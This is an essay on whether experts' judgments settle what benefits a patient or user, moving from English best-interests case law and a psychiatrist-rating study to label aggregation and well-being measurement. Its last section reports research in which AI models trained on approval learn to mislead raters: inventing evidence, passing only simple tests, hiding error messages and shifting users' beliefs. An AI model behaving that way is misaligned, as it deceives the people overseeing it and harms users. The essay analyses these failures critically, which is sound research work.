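In 2000 the Court of Appeal separated best interests from accepted medical opinion. In *Re A (Male Sterilisation)*, Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss held that a doctor has two duties to a patient who can't consent. The doctor must act in line with competent professional opinion and must also act in the patient's best interests, which include "medical, emotional and all other welfare issues".

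The Court of Appeal's decision in *SL v SL* (2000), usually called *Re S*, shows why the duties have to be separate. S was 29, had severe learning difficulties and lived with her mother. Her periods distressed her, and she was frightened of hospitals. Her mother wanted her to have a hysterectomy, which would end her periods with a single operation. The medical witnesses preferred to try a hormonal coil first. It would probably reduce or stop the bleeding, but doctors would have to replace it about every five years under general anaesthetic.

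The trial judge noted that neither of the two gynaecological experts had said immediate surgery was outside the range of treatments responsible doctors would accept. He declared both treatments lawful and left S's mother to discuss with the doctors which to use. The Court of Appeal held that he had misused the *Bolam* test, which could establish at the outset that a proposed treatment was medically respectable but could not help in choosing between respectable treatments. The judge had to make that choice, and the best interests test "ought, logically, to give only one answer".

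The logic isn't quite so simple, because two treatments could be equally good, or neither might be better if the weights are vague. Lord Justice Thorpe also gave a practical reason for choosing one, because hearing that two treatments are both lawful doesn't help a family or its doctors. This reason for a final verdict applies even when the options are too close to rank. Still, the Court of Appeal was right to see a problem with the trial judge's approach, because the *Bolam* test treats every respectable disagreement among experts as a tie. When psychiatrists rate the same answer differently, the case may be close, or one of them may be wrong.

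The Court of Appeal also reversed the trial judge because he had given the doctors' evidence too *little* weight. One expert, whom he had found impressive, thought that a hysterectomy for periods like S's was "outside all bounds" unless the coil had failed. She expected better treatments within about five years. The judge had misunderstood one of her answers and hadn't mentioned others. So the appeal judges treated the doctors as knowledgeable but fallible witnesses. They denied that medical opinion settles what is best for a patient, but they faulted the trial judge for departing from it without good grounds.

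In *Re A (Male Sterilisation)*, Lord Justice Thorpe proposed a balance sheet to help judges weigh the evidence. The judge first lists a treatment's certain benefits and drawbacks, then adds the possible ones with an estimate of how likely each is. The treatment is probably in the person's best interests only if the benefits clearly outweigh the drawbacks.

Like a list of goods, a balance sheet with "pain" in one column and "time with family" in the other doesn't determine how much either counts. In *Re A (A Child)* (2016), the Court of Appeal warned for the second time against using such sheets mechanically and failing to give the more important factors their proper weight. The warning makes sense only if some weightings are wrong, even if nobody can write down the right one in advance.

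In *Best Interests, the Power of the Medical Profession*, Quigley (2008) worries that the courts had only replaced "doctor knows best" with "judge knows best". Doctors, unlike most judges, have often come to know the patient and the family. If a treatment were in someone's best interests simply because a judge said so, this objection would be hard to answer, because the law would still be a game of scorer's discretion, with a new scorer. But the trial judge in *Re S* had the authority to decide, and a higher court still held that he got it wrong. The objection is better understood as a claim that doctors would make fewer mistakes than judges. Quigley also reports one scholar's finding that courts had rarely departed from what doctors proposed.

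### The patient's point of view

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 put the best interests test into statute. Anyone who decides for a person under the Act has to consider that person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult those who care for the person where practicable. The Act also protects people who *reasonably believe* that they are acting in the person's best interests. Doctors therefore kept much of the protection the judges in *Re F* wanted for them, but under the Act a reasonable belief can still be wrong.

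*Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013) was the first case under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 to reach the UK Supreme Court. David James had been a professional musician for more than 50 years. He went into hospital in May 2012, caught an infection, and spent months on a ventilator. He had a stroke and a cardiac arrest, and could no longer make decisions about his treatment. But he still recognised his wife and son, kissed his wife when she leaned over him, and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone.

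The hospital asked for permission to withhold three treatments if Mr James got worse: powerful drugs for low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and attempts to restart his heart. His doctors all thought these would not be in his best interests. His family disagreed, saying he had been determined to beat cancer and would feel the same way now. An independent specialist sided with the doctors, but his first report had opposed even the current treatment on the ground that Mr James would never function as a musician again. The specialist later withdrew this, and the trial judge gave his opinion no extra weight.

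The judge refused the hospital's request in early December. He thought the case for withholding treatment undervalued Mr James's family life, and it was too soon to rule the treatments out. Mr James's condition then became much worse. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 21 December, and Mr James died ten days later.

The UK Supreme Court held that the trial judge had approached the question correctly, and that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the new evidence but for the wrong reasons. One Court of Appeal judge had asked what a reasonable patient would want. Lady Hale, writing for all five Supreme Court judges, replied that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view", meaning this patient's own wishes and values, as far as they can be discovered. She added that his wishes need not prevail, because "We cannot always have what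 we want". Even a patient who can decide for himself can't order a doctor to provide a treatment, though he may refuse one.

Lady Hale also wrote that she would probably have ruled against restarting his heart, even on the evidence the trial judge had. But if the trial judge applied the law correctly, an appeal court may interfere only if it is satisfied that the decision was wrong, and it should be very slow to conclude that in a case this difficult. An appeal judge can therefore let a decision stand even if she would have decided differently.

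Her simplest example of how attitudes count is food. Giving a patient food he dislikes can't be in his best interests when other food is just as nourishing, because his dislike is part of what makes the other meal better for him. But if the only food he liked would make him seriously ill, his liking it wouldn't settle whether it was in his best interests. Attitudes can also be evidence. Mr James's determination to beat cancer suggested how much discomfort he would accept for more time with his family, though it didn't make a kidney machine good for him.

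The doctors could estimate how likely each treatment was to succeed and how much it would hurt. They had no special knowledge of how much another month of visits was worth to Mr James, and his family's evidence about that could be better than theirs. The user's case is easier because the assistant can ask her how much the criticism hurts and how much she would miss her friend. The three psychologists scored both answers without knowing either of these things.

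## What do disagreement and error among experts show?

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, gave three real psychiatrists much the same job as the three invented psychologists. The psychiatrists scored AI answers to people with mental health problems against a shared list of criteria, and they often disagreed. Whether this means there was nothing for them to be right about depends on why they disagreed.

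### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues wrote prompts in which imaginary users described symptoms of depression, psychosis, addiction, ADHD and other conditions. They varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. One drinker admits to drinking far more than before, while another mentions only that an after-work routine has become more elaborate. Four AI models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 prompts.

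The psychiatrists first met for 90 minutes to go through the scales, score some practice answers and discuss where they differed. Each then scored all 360 answers alone, from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each one. Afterwards, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Scores vary partly because some answers are better than others, but also because some raters are more generous than others, and because a rater can react to a particular answer in a way that the others don't. The ICC is the share of the variation that comes from differences between the answers:

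ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

If the psychiatrists had always given the same score as one another, the ICC would have been 1. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. These were the results for a single rater, with each psychiatrist's average score:

| Factor | ICC | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
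| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores makes them more reliable, because individual quirks partly cancel out. But even the averages had a reliability of only 0.22 for boundaries and 0.56 for active listening, the highest of the eight. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and hallucinations, with an average deviation of 0.60 points, and least about answers on ADHD, with 0.46.

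The boundaries factor covers how clearly an answer explains what an AI can and can't do, and when the user needs a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 (96%) of the 170 answers that A gave a 4.

In the interviews, A said they first checked whether each answer could hurt someone. B worried about answers so cold that the user would close the chat and never try again. C thought cultural context was crucial. C gave a high score for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

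Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but defensible clinical philosophies. They call the conflict normative because it concerns what an AI ought to do, and they doubt that more practice with the scales would remove it. They object to averaging the scores because a 2 and a 4 would become a 3, which neither psychiatrist believes is right. Instead, they would ask experts to declare their approach before they start, and keep the scores from different approaches separate. They also want others to repeat the study with more panels before anyone draws broader conclusions.

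### Other explanations

The interviews make a conflict of values plausible, at least for boundaries, but the wording of the scale could explain much of the same disagreement. A 2 for boundaries means "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". A 4 means that the answer states its role clearly and recommends professional care when warranted. An answer might sensibly suggest seeing a doctor but never mention that it comes from an AI. It would lack a disclaimer, as in a 2, but it wouldn't overstep. C seems to have gone by the missing disclaimer, and A by the sensible advice. Researchers could test this by scoring disclaimers and overstepping on separate scales. A and C might then agree on both. They might still disagree about how much a disclaimer matters, but that conflict would be narrower than one between two philosophies of care.

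The ICC can also make disagreement look worse than it is. Suppose one psychiatrist scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 1, 2 and 3. They agree exactly about which answer is best and by how much. Yet the variance is 1 between answers and 2 between raters, so the ICC is only 1/3, which counts as poor. If both score every answer, this constant gap doesn't affect which answer scores highest. Jafari and colleagues used only versions of the ICC that count such gaps as disagreement, and A was more generous than C on six of the eight factors.

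A constant gap can't fully explain the boundaries scores, because C gave 92% of all the answers a 2 and so barely ranked them. This also makes the 96% less striking, since C usually gave a 2 whatever A thought of the answer. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.20 for boundaries. Jafari and colleagues describe this as worse than chance and infer that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But if one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be strongly negative even though they hadn't disagreed about which answers were better.

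The paper's portrait of C also depends on reading the harm scales in the opposite direction from the rubric. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as indicating more harm. They infer from C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 that C found the answers the most dangerous as well as the least adequate, and they take this as a sign of a unified outlook. But if the psychiatrists followed the rubric, which they had on the screen while scoring, C found the answers the safest. If they instead used higher scores for more harm, all three thought that a typical answer from these models was close to the most harmful possible, which is hard to believe. So C's low scores for boundaries probably don't reflect general alarm about AI, and they fit well with a strict reading of one scale.

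The psychiatrists also had to guess who the answers were for. B pointed out in the interview that two raters may imagine different people. If A imagines a user who sees a therapist every week, and C imagines one who has nobody else to ask, the same answer could be harmless for A's user and harmful for C's. Both psychiatrists could be right about the person they have in mind. Giving them all the same detailed history of each user would show how much of their disagreement comes from imagining different users.

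Finally, disagreement among three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, doesn't show that psychiatry contains three corresponding philosophies. Each of them scored each answer only once, so nobody knows how closely C's scores would have matched if C had scored the same answers again a month later. Random lapses can't explain a gap of 1.7 points over 360 answers, but they may explain some of the smaller differences.

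Some of the conflict is probably about values, but the study doesn't show how much. Jafari and colleagues go further and suggest that in such fields ground truth is "constructed rather than discovered". They cite B's remark that "There's no blood test for a good response". But the lack of a test shows only that it is hard to find out who is right, as it would be if engineers disagreed about the strength of a bridge that nobody ever loaded. A's complaint that psychiatrists are only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk is about experts getting facts wrong.

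### What disagreement can prove

If two experts give incompatible answers to a question that has a correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. But disagreement doesn't by itself show that the question has a correct answer. People also disagree about whether pineapple tastes good, and neither side has to be wrong.

Disagreement also cannot show that there is no correct answer. Jafari and colleagues mention trials of the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, in which pairs of clinicians assessed the same patients. Their agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It would be strange to infer from this that patients with the less reliable diagnoses had nothing in particular wrong with them.

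Disagreement is a problem for the constitution version of the argument, on which the experts' verdicts make an answer good for the user. If three experts score an answer 4, 4 and 2, a defender has to say which verdict counts. The mean is 3.3 and the median is 4. Developers can reasonably use either to summarize the evidence, but it is hard to believe that the user's welfare depends on that choice.

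### One true label or several

A developer with conflicting scores can treat them as imperfect evidence of a single truth. Dawid and Skene introduced the classic method for this in 1979, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes how many later models build on it. Suppose several psychologists have each said yes or no to whether each of a thousand answers would benefit the user. The method works roughly as follows:

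1. Guess the true label of each answer, for example by taking the majority's.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and work out how often each psychologist says yes when the truth is yes and when it is no.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate how probable each label is, so that reliable psychologists count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In symbols, the method looks for the error rates *a* that maximise

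Σᵢ log Σ_z p(z) Πⱼ p(yᵢⱼ | z, aⱼ)

where yᵢⱼ is psychologist *j*'s label for answer *i*, aⱼ stands for that psychologist's error rates, and *z* runs over the possible true labels. The method can overrule a majority. Suppose a psychologist who is right 90% of the time says yes, and two who are right 60% of the time say no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the weight for yes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for no is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. Yes is four times as likely.

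Multiplying these probabilities assumes that the psychologists make their mistakes independently. The true labels are also unknown, so the method can estimate a psychologist's error rates only by comparing her labels with everyone else's. Someone who is right when all the others are wrong will look unreliable. In the psychiatrists' study, C's 2s for boundaries would count for very little, because C gave them to nearly every answer. That would be sensible if C misread the scale, but a mistake if C was the only one who saw how much disclaimers matter.

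The method assumes a single truth rather than establishing one. If someone applied it to people's favourite ice cream flavours, it would still produce a "true" favourite and an error rate for everyone who preferred another.

Perspectivists would keep the conflicting labels. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), they think the usual methods fail when raters often disagree in ways that matter, and when a combined label doesn't represent what people think. Some train models on each rater's labels separately, and others on the whole spread of labels. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) distinguishes weak perspectivists, who collect and analyse the separate labels, from strong ones, who also use them to train and evaluate models. It warns that disagreement doesn't always reflect a real difference in how people see something.

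Keeping a minority's labels doesn't guarantee that a model will learn from them. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested several kinds of perspectivist algorithm on a large collection of datasets with graded ratings. In general, the algorithms were better at predicting raters who tended to agree with the others. Models are therefore likely to be worst at predicting dissenters like C, whose views perspectivists particularly want to preserve.

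Which approach is better depends on what the developer asked. If the question was whether a joke offends *you*, every rater can be right, so estimating their error rates makes no sense. If the question was whether talking to the friend would benefit the user, a yes and a no can't both be right. In that case, a model that perfectly predicted C's scores would have learned about C, but not necessarily about the user. Still, separate scores take little space to store, and a developer who keeps only the average can't later check which expert was right.

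*Beyond Consensus* mentions one intermediate method, NUTMEG, which estimates a label for each demographic group instead of a single consensus. C's point that an answer can suit one cultural community and be wrong for another gives some support to this approach. For welfare, though, the relevant groups would be groups of users, not raters.

### When experts share a mistake

Suppose three psychologists each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. The majority of eleven such psychologists would be right about 98.8% of the time.

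If the psychologists share every error, the majority is right only 80% of the time, whatever the size of the panel. Real panels probably share some errors but not others. Suppose that on one question in ten, something they all learned in training misleads the whole panel. On the other questions they err independently, and each psychologist is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right about 87% of the time, and adding more psychologists cannot raise this above 90%.

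The three psychologists who share every error are unanimous on every question and would have a perfect ICC, but their majority would be correct less often than that of the three independent psychologists, who are unanimous on only 52% of questions. A developer who doesn't know the correct answers might therefore mistake agreement for accuracy. The developer couldn't detect the shared errors from the panel's scores and would have to look for evidence outside the panel.

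### Doctors and disabled people

Doctors' views of disability may be an example of a shared mistake. Iezzoni, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *Physicians’ Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care*, surveyed American physicians in seven specialties, and 714 responded, a rate of 61%. The survey found that 82.4% of the physicians thought people with significant disability have a little or a lot worse overall quality of life than people without disability. The figure was similar for physicians who had a significant disability themselves or in the family (84.0%) and for the rest (81.7%).

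Disabled people often describe their own lives more favorably than outsiders do. For *The disability paradox* (1999), Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those whose disabilities were moderate to serious, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger call this a paradox because most outsiders think such lives are undesirable.

Iezzoni and colleagues suggest that many physicians are biased and mention the paradox in support, but the two figures don't contradict each other. The physicians compared two groups, whereas the interviewees rated their own lives. If 80% of people without disabilities would call their lives good or excellent, the interviewees' 54.3% would support the physicians' view. The physicians also answered a question about disability in general, which includes conditions as different as deafness and serious mental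 illness.

A better test would ask both sides the same question. *Surrogate Wars* reports that only 18% of physicians imagined they would be glad to be alive with a severe spinal cord injury, while 92% of people who had one were glad to be alive. Such a large gap would be hard to explain away. However, *Surrogate Wars* credits these figures to a paper by Iezzoni and colleagues that doesn't seem to contain them, so they need a better source.

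Iezzoni and colleagues describe one clear error. Some physicians believe that no patient with a spinal cord injury can feel pain below the injury, so they have refused to give anaesthetic for procedures such as taking a skin sample from the lower leg, and some of their patients were in excruciating pain. The physician and the patient disagree about the same question, whether the procedure hurts, and the patient is in a far better position to know. Three physicians with this belief would all give full marks to the advice "no anaesthetic needed".

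### Have the patients just adapted?

Someone who trusts the physicians can reply that disabled people have got used to their situation. On this view, a person who has given up hope of walking, working or travelling may sincerely say that her life is good because she now expects less. Objective list theorists should take this reply seriously, since they deny that being content with a life makes it good.

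The simplest version of the reply is that people use the scale differently. Somebody who has been very ill may say "very good" about a life that a healthy person would call fair. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this happens. For example, people tend to rate their health against that of others about their own age. But it cites research suggesting that this can't be the main reason patients and healthy people disagree. It also says that healthy people misjudge what a disability would be like because they concentrate on what would change, forget how much of life would stay the same, and underestimate how far people adapt.

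*A Matter of Taste?* argues that people who have the progressive nerve disease ALS and use a feeding tube answer questions about quality of life by reporting the good things they still experience, without weighing them against the bad. If so, an answer of "good" in Albrecht and Devlieger's interviews may not have been an overall judgment of the person's life.

Adaptation also has limits. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* cites earlier findings that becoming disabled can lower people's self-reported well-being, in some cases over the long term.

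More importantly, "adaptation" can mean gaining new goods or ceasing to want missing ones. A man who loses his sight may learn to read braille, find work he can do and make new friends. He then has more knowledge, achievement and friendship than he had just after losing his sight, and an objective list theorist should agree that his life has improved. Another man may stop wanting friends. Both might call their lives good, but a researcher could tell them apart by asking how often they see people and what they do all day.

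People can also change their minds about what matters, and this isn't obviously a loss. *Assessing the relative importance of key quality of life dimensions* found that people with and without disabilities ranked the parts of a good life differently. In general, those with disabilities gave more importance to safety, self-care, control and independence than to vision, hearing and mobility. They may have adjusted their priorities to what they can have. But people who have always been able to see may also overrate sight, because they have never learned how well they could live without it.

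### New weights for blindness

The Global Burden of Disease study has replaced experts' judgments with other people's on a large scale. It estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. Researchers multiply the number of people with a condition by its disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (a loss equivalent to death). If blindness has a weight of 0.6, a thousand people who live with it for a year lose the equivalent of 600 years of healthy life.

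In the 1990s, a small group of health professionals set these weights. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012) surveyed the general public instead. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,328 people took part online. Participants heard or read short descriptions of two imaginary people and chose the healthier one. Some online participants also compared the benefits of saving lives with those of preventing illness, and the researchers used these answers to place all 220 conditions on the scale from 0 to 1.

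The new weights broadly agreed with the ones then in use, with a correlation of 0.70, but some of them changed a great deal:

| Condition | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blindness | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Infertility | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Amputated fingers | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Untreated epilepsy | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Acute low back pain | 0.06 | 0.27 |

The public gave blindness a lower weight than the professionals had, and back pain a higher one, but the two groups answered different questions. The original study hadn't clearly separated health from welfare, whereas Salomon and colleagues asked only about health. A blind woman can be healthy and still find life harder than if she could see. Salomon and colleagues think the change of question may partly explain the lower weight for blindness, in which case the professionals and the public could both have been right.

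The public's answers were also surprisingly consistent across surveys. Each survey's results had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the combined results, except in Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. Salomon and colleagues take this as evidence of common values across cultures. It may well be, but all respondents were given the same short descriptions, so a gap in a description could mislead people in different countries in the same way. Salomon and colleagues suspect that profound deafness got a low weight partly because its description left out the anxiety or depression that can come with it. They also suspect that naming drug use as the cause of a condition led some people to express disapproval instead of judging how healthy the person was.

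One reason to ask professionals is that they know many conditions and can compare them. People with a condition know it best, but they may have adapted to it and may not know the others. The usual argument for asking the public is that its views should inform policy in a democracy. That is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't show that the public is more likely to be right about blindness. Later versions of the study have continued to use the public's answers. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the 2021 version, describes weights from surveys in nine countries and an online survey.

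### Checking judgments with other judgments

Researchers who measure well-being use a standard procedure, called construct validation, to test whether their questionnaires work. A construct is something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or life satisfaction. Alexandrova and Haybron (2016), in *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, identify three requirements. The questionnaire should draw on a plausible theory of the construct, people's answers should show that its questions measure the same thing, and the scores should fit with whatever else researchers know.

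For example, the Satisfaction with Life Scale has five items. Its developers found that a single factor accounted for 66% of the variation in people's answers, so the items seem to measure one thing. Scores correlated more strongly with other measures of life satisfaction than with measures of related things such as self-esteem. Interviewers also rated 53 elderly people in Illinois on how active they were and how keen they were to direct their own learning. These ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43, which researchers in the field consider adequate.

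A developer could test the psychologists' scores in the same way. If the scores measure benefit, people who follow high-scoring advice should regret it less a year later, and those close to them should notice an improvement. The scores also shouldn't depend much on the length of an answer.

But a sceptic will object that all these checks are judgments too. The user judges that she doesn't regret talking to her friend, her sister judges that she seems happier, and the developer judges that regret and happiness are the right things to check. The checking never ends if every judgment needs another to support it, and if it does end, it seems to end at somebody's attitude. The standard would then still depend on attitudes, though on those of more people than the three psychologists.

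Coherentists answer that no single judgment has to support all the others. Alexandrova and Haybron compare measuring well-being with measuring temperature. The first makers of thermometers had no list of true temperatures to check them against, so they compared thermometers with one another, with freezing and boiling water, and with what felt hot or cold. When the results conflicted, they sometimes corrected an instrument and sometimes their idea of temperature. Every correction took judgment, but nobody thinks that judgment makes water hot. In *Well-Being Coherentism*, Hersch (2020) recommends this approach over two others. Philosophers have tended to start with a theory and leave measurement for later, while social scientists have tended to develop measures without a philosophical foundation.

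The checks are useful because they can go wrong for different reasons. The user may want to believe she chose well, her sister may dislike the friend, and the psychologists may all have learned the same fashionable theory. If they still agree, the simplest explanation is often that talking did her good. The majority view of three psychologists is also better evidence when they judge independently than when they share every error.

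The coherentist answer has limits, though. Alexandrova and Haybron think that validation works better in theory than in practice. They imagine two measures of well-being that both correlate with money, relationships, health and work, but differ on whether relationships or money matters more. Researchers could find both sets of correlations plausible and declare both measures valid, even if one was wrong.

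Something similar has happened with real measures. People's evaluations of their lives as a whole are more closely related to material prosperity, while their reports of their feelings are more closely related to whether others treat them with respect, whether they have friends to count on, and whether they learned something new the day before. Statistics can't determine which is the better measure of well-being. Alexandrova and Haybron think researchers need to ask what well-being is, and complain that they usually avoid the question.

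Fumagalli (2022) argues in *A Reformed Division of Labor for the Science of Well-Being* that even a perfectly validated questionnaire may measure something that doesn't matter much. One proposed measure, the U-index, is the proportion of time that people spend in an unpleasant state. Researchers might measure this accurately, but they would still have to decide whether an exhausted mother with a new baby has a worse life than a bored man with nothing to do. Fumagalli expects better instruments to remove some differences between measures, but expects others to persist because researchers are trying to measure different things.

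Some philosophers would reject the coherentist answer because they don't think any survey could show whether friendship is good in itself. If they are right, the checks could all agree and still measure only satisfaction. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could accept the same data about a contented man with no friends and disagree about how well his life is going. But they would agree about the patient with the spinal injury, since hedonists think pain is bad, hardly anyone wants it, and few lists of goods would include a needless operation without anaesthetic. People can therefore show that physicians are wrong about such a patient without first settling what welfare is.

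## What changes when an AI system is optimised to win expert approval?

Training an AI system on experts' verdicts is in effect a search for mistakes the experts will make. Training tests many answers and makes the ones that win approval more common, including those the experts approve by mistake. The physicians who refused anaesthetic to patients with spinal injuries were also wrong, but nobody had gone looking for a mistake they would make.

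### When approval stops being evidence

An expert's approval is evidence that an answer will benefit the user only while what makes the answer beneficial also helps to cause the approval. In the same way, smoke is evidence of fire because fires cause smoke, and it is much weaker evidence in a theatre with a smoke machine. The benefit of talking to the friend comes too late to cause the psychologist's score directly, but the accuracy of the friend's criticisms can both raise the score now, because the psychologist notices it, and benefit the user later. If a warm tone alone would have earned the same 8, the score is evidence only of a warm tone.

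Some invented numbers show how training can weaken the link. Suppose a panel approves 90% of beneficial answers and 20% of the rest, and half of all answers are beneficial. The probability that an approved answer is beneficial is then

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.82

The developer now trains the system on the panel's approval. On half of the questions, the system already gives beneficial answers and continues to do so. On the other half it never finds advice that would help, but it learns to write unhelpful answers that win approval 85% of the time. For every 1,000 answers, the results are:

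| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial answers | 500 | 500 |
| Beneficial answers that win approval | 450 | 450 |
| Unhelpful answers that win approval | 100 | 425 |
| All answers that win approval | 550 | 875 |
| Probability that an approved answer is beneficial | 82% | 51% |
| Probability that a rejected answer is beneficial | 11% | 40% |

Approval has risen from 55% to 87.5%, but the share of answers that are beneficial is still 50%. Before training, the panel's approval multiplied the odds that an answer was beneficial by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). Now it multiplies them by about 1.06, so it is hardly evidence of benefit. The psychologists still approve nine in ten beneficial answers and needn't have become careless, because the bad answers have become more convincing.

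Training on approval doesn't have to produce this result. If the system had given more answers like the ones the panel approved at first, about 82% of its answers would have been beneficial. Approval could also reach 87.5% if the panel stayed as discerning as before and 96% of the answers were beneficial. A developer who looks only at the approval rate can't distinguish that success from the failure in the table. Which of them happens depends partly on what is easier to learn. On some questions, persuasive bad advice may be much easier to produce than good advice.

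On the constitution version, approval makes an answer beneficial, so benefit rose from 55% to 87.5%, and no approved answer can be unhelpful. Suppose one of the improved answers is "End the friendship". The new draft gives the same advice as the old one, but it includes a line saying that some of the criticisms may be fair and a mention of "boundaries", and the panel now approves it. A user who follows either draft loses the same friend, yet on the constitution version only the new draft benefits her.

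### Three routes to approval

Experts may approve an unhelpful answer because they misjudge it, because they lack information they need, or because the system has changed them. These failures require different amounts of contact between the system and the experts, so a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

A model can learn to give answers that people misjudge without interacting with those people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. A verifier that imitated human ratings supplied the reward. Afterwards, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment. With one verifier, their approval rose by 6 percentage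 points, while the model's accuracy barely changed. They accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before the model's training and 65.1% after it. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

Wen and colleagues found much the same in programming. Students who checked programs tended to write a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests. The rate at which students accepted wrong programs then rose by 18.3 percentage points. With more time, people might have caught many of these mistakes. But the researchers could count the mistakes only because they had thorough tests for the programs and, for the reading passages, answers from people who had read them without a time limit. Nobody has a comparable record of how the user's next ten years would go with and without her friend.

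Hiding information requires control over what the judges see, but not contact with the judges themselves. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. The person who rates its work sees only the log. If that person takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for suppressing them. In general, the rater estimates

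G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where *s* is what actually happened, o(s) is what the rater saw of it, B is how probable the rater then thinks each possible course of events s′ is, and G is how good that course of events would be. Training maximises the average of G_obs instead of G.

Suppose the assistant has had a long conversation with the user, and the psychologists see only a summary of it. Dropping the friend is worth 7 to her if the criticisms are unfair and 2 if they are accurate. The conversation has shown that they are accurate, but the summary leaves this out. If the psychologists think there is a 20% chance that the criticisms are accurate, they will estimate the value of dropping the friend as 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6. They may have reasoned well from what they saw, but the optimiser will treat advice worth 2 as if it were worth 6.

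Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that a system looks better by making people overestimate it more. They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which a system does worse work to avoid being underestimated. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting showing how much work he has done and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, and the policy that looks best isn't the best, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both compared with the policy that is. So a developer can't solve the problem just by hiring more suspicious psychologists, because the assistant might then pad its answers with justifications that are no use to the user.

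One remedy is to take account of what the raters couldn't see. This produced the best behaviour in three of four small simulations where ordinary training failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings were consistent with more than one account of what the rater valued. The remedy also requires knowing what raters believe about the things they can't see, and those beliefs may differ between raters.

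A system can learn to change its judges only if its outputs reach them and training rewards the verdicts they give afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later one at +100. If each rating counts as Bob gives it, the total for converting him is positive from the third recommendation onwards. A panel could change in a similar way. After reading an assistant's drafts for a year, the psychologists might come to believe that critical friends are "toxic" and sincerely give "End the friendship" an 8.

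A developer can block this route during training by using a fixed verifier, because drafts cannot change how it scores them. But a fixed verifier can still have weaknesses that the system can exploit, and one that learned from partial information will repeat the raters' mistakes. If the developer later collects new scores from psychologists who have been reading the system's drafts, those scores can also carry the psychologists' changed opinions into the next round of training.

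Making the system less far-sighted doesn't reliably block the route either. A system that counts only immediate rewards gains nothing by spending months converting the psychologists. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that clickbait is rewarded immediately, while users lose trust in the recommendations later. A system that looked further ahead would avoid clickbait.

### Which judges could fix the standard?

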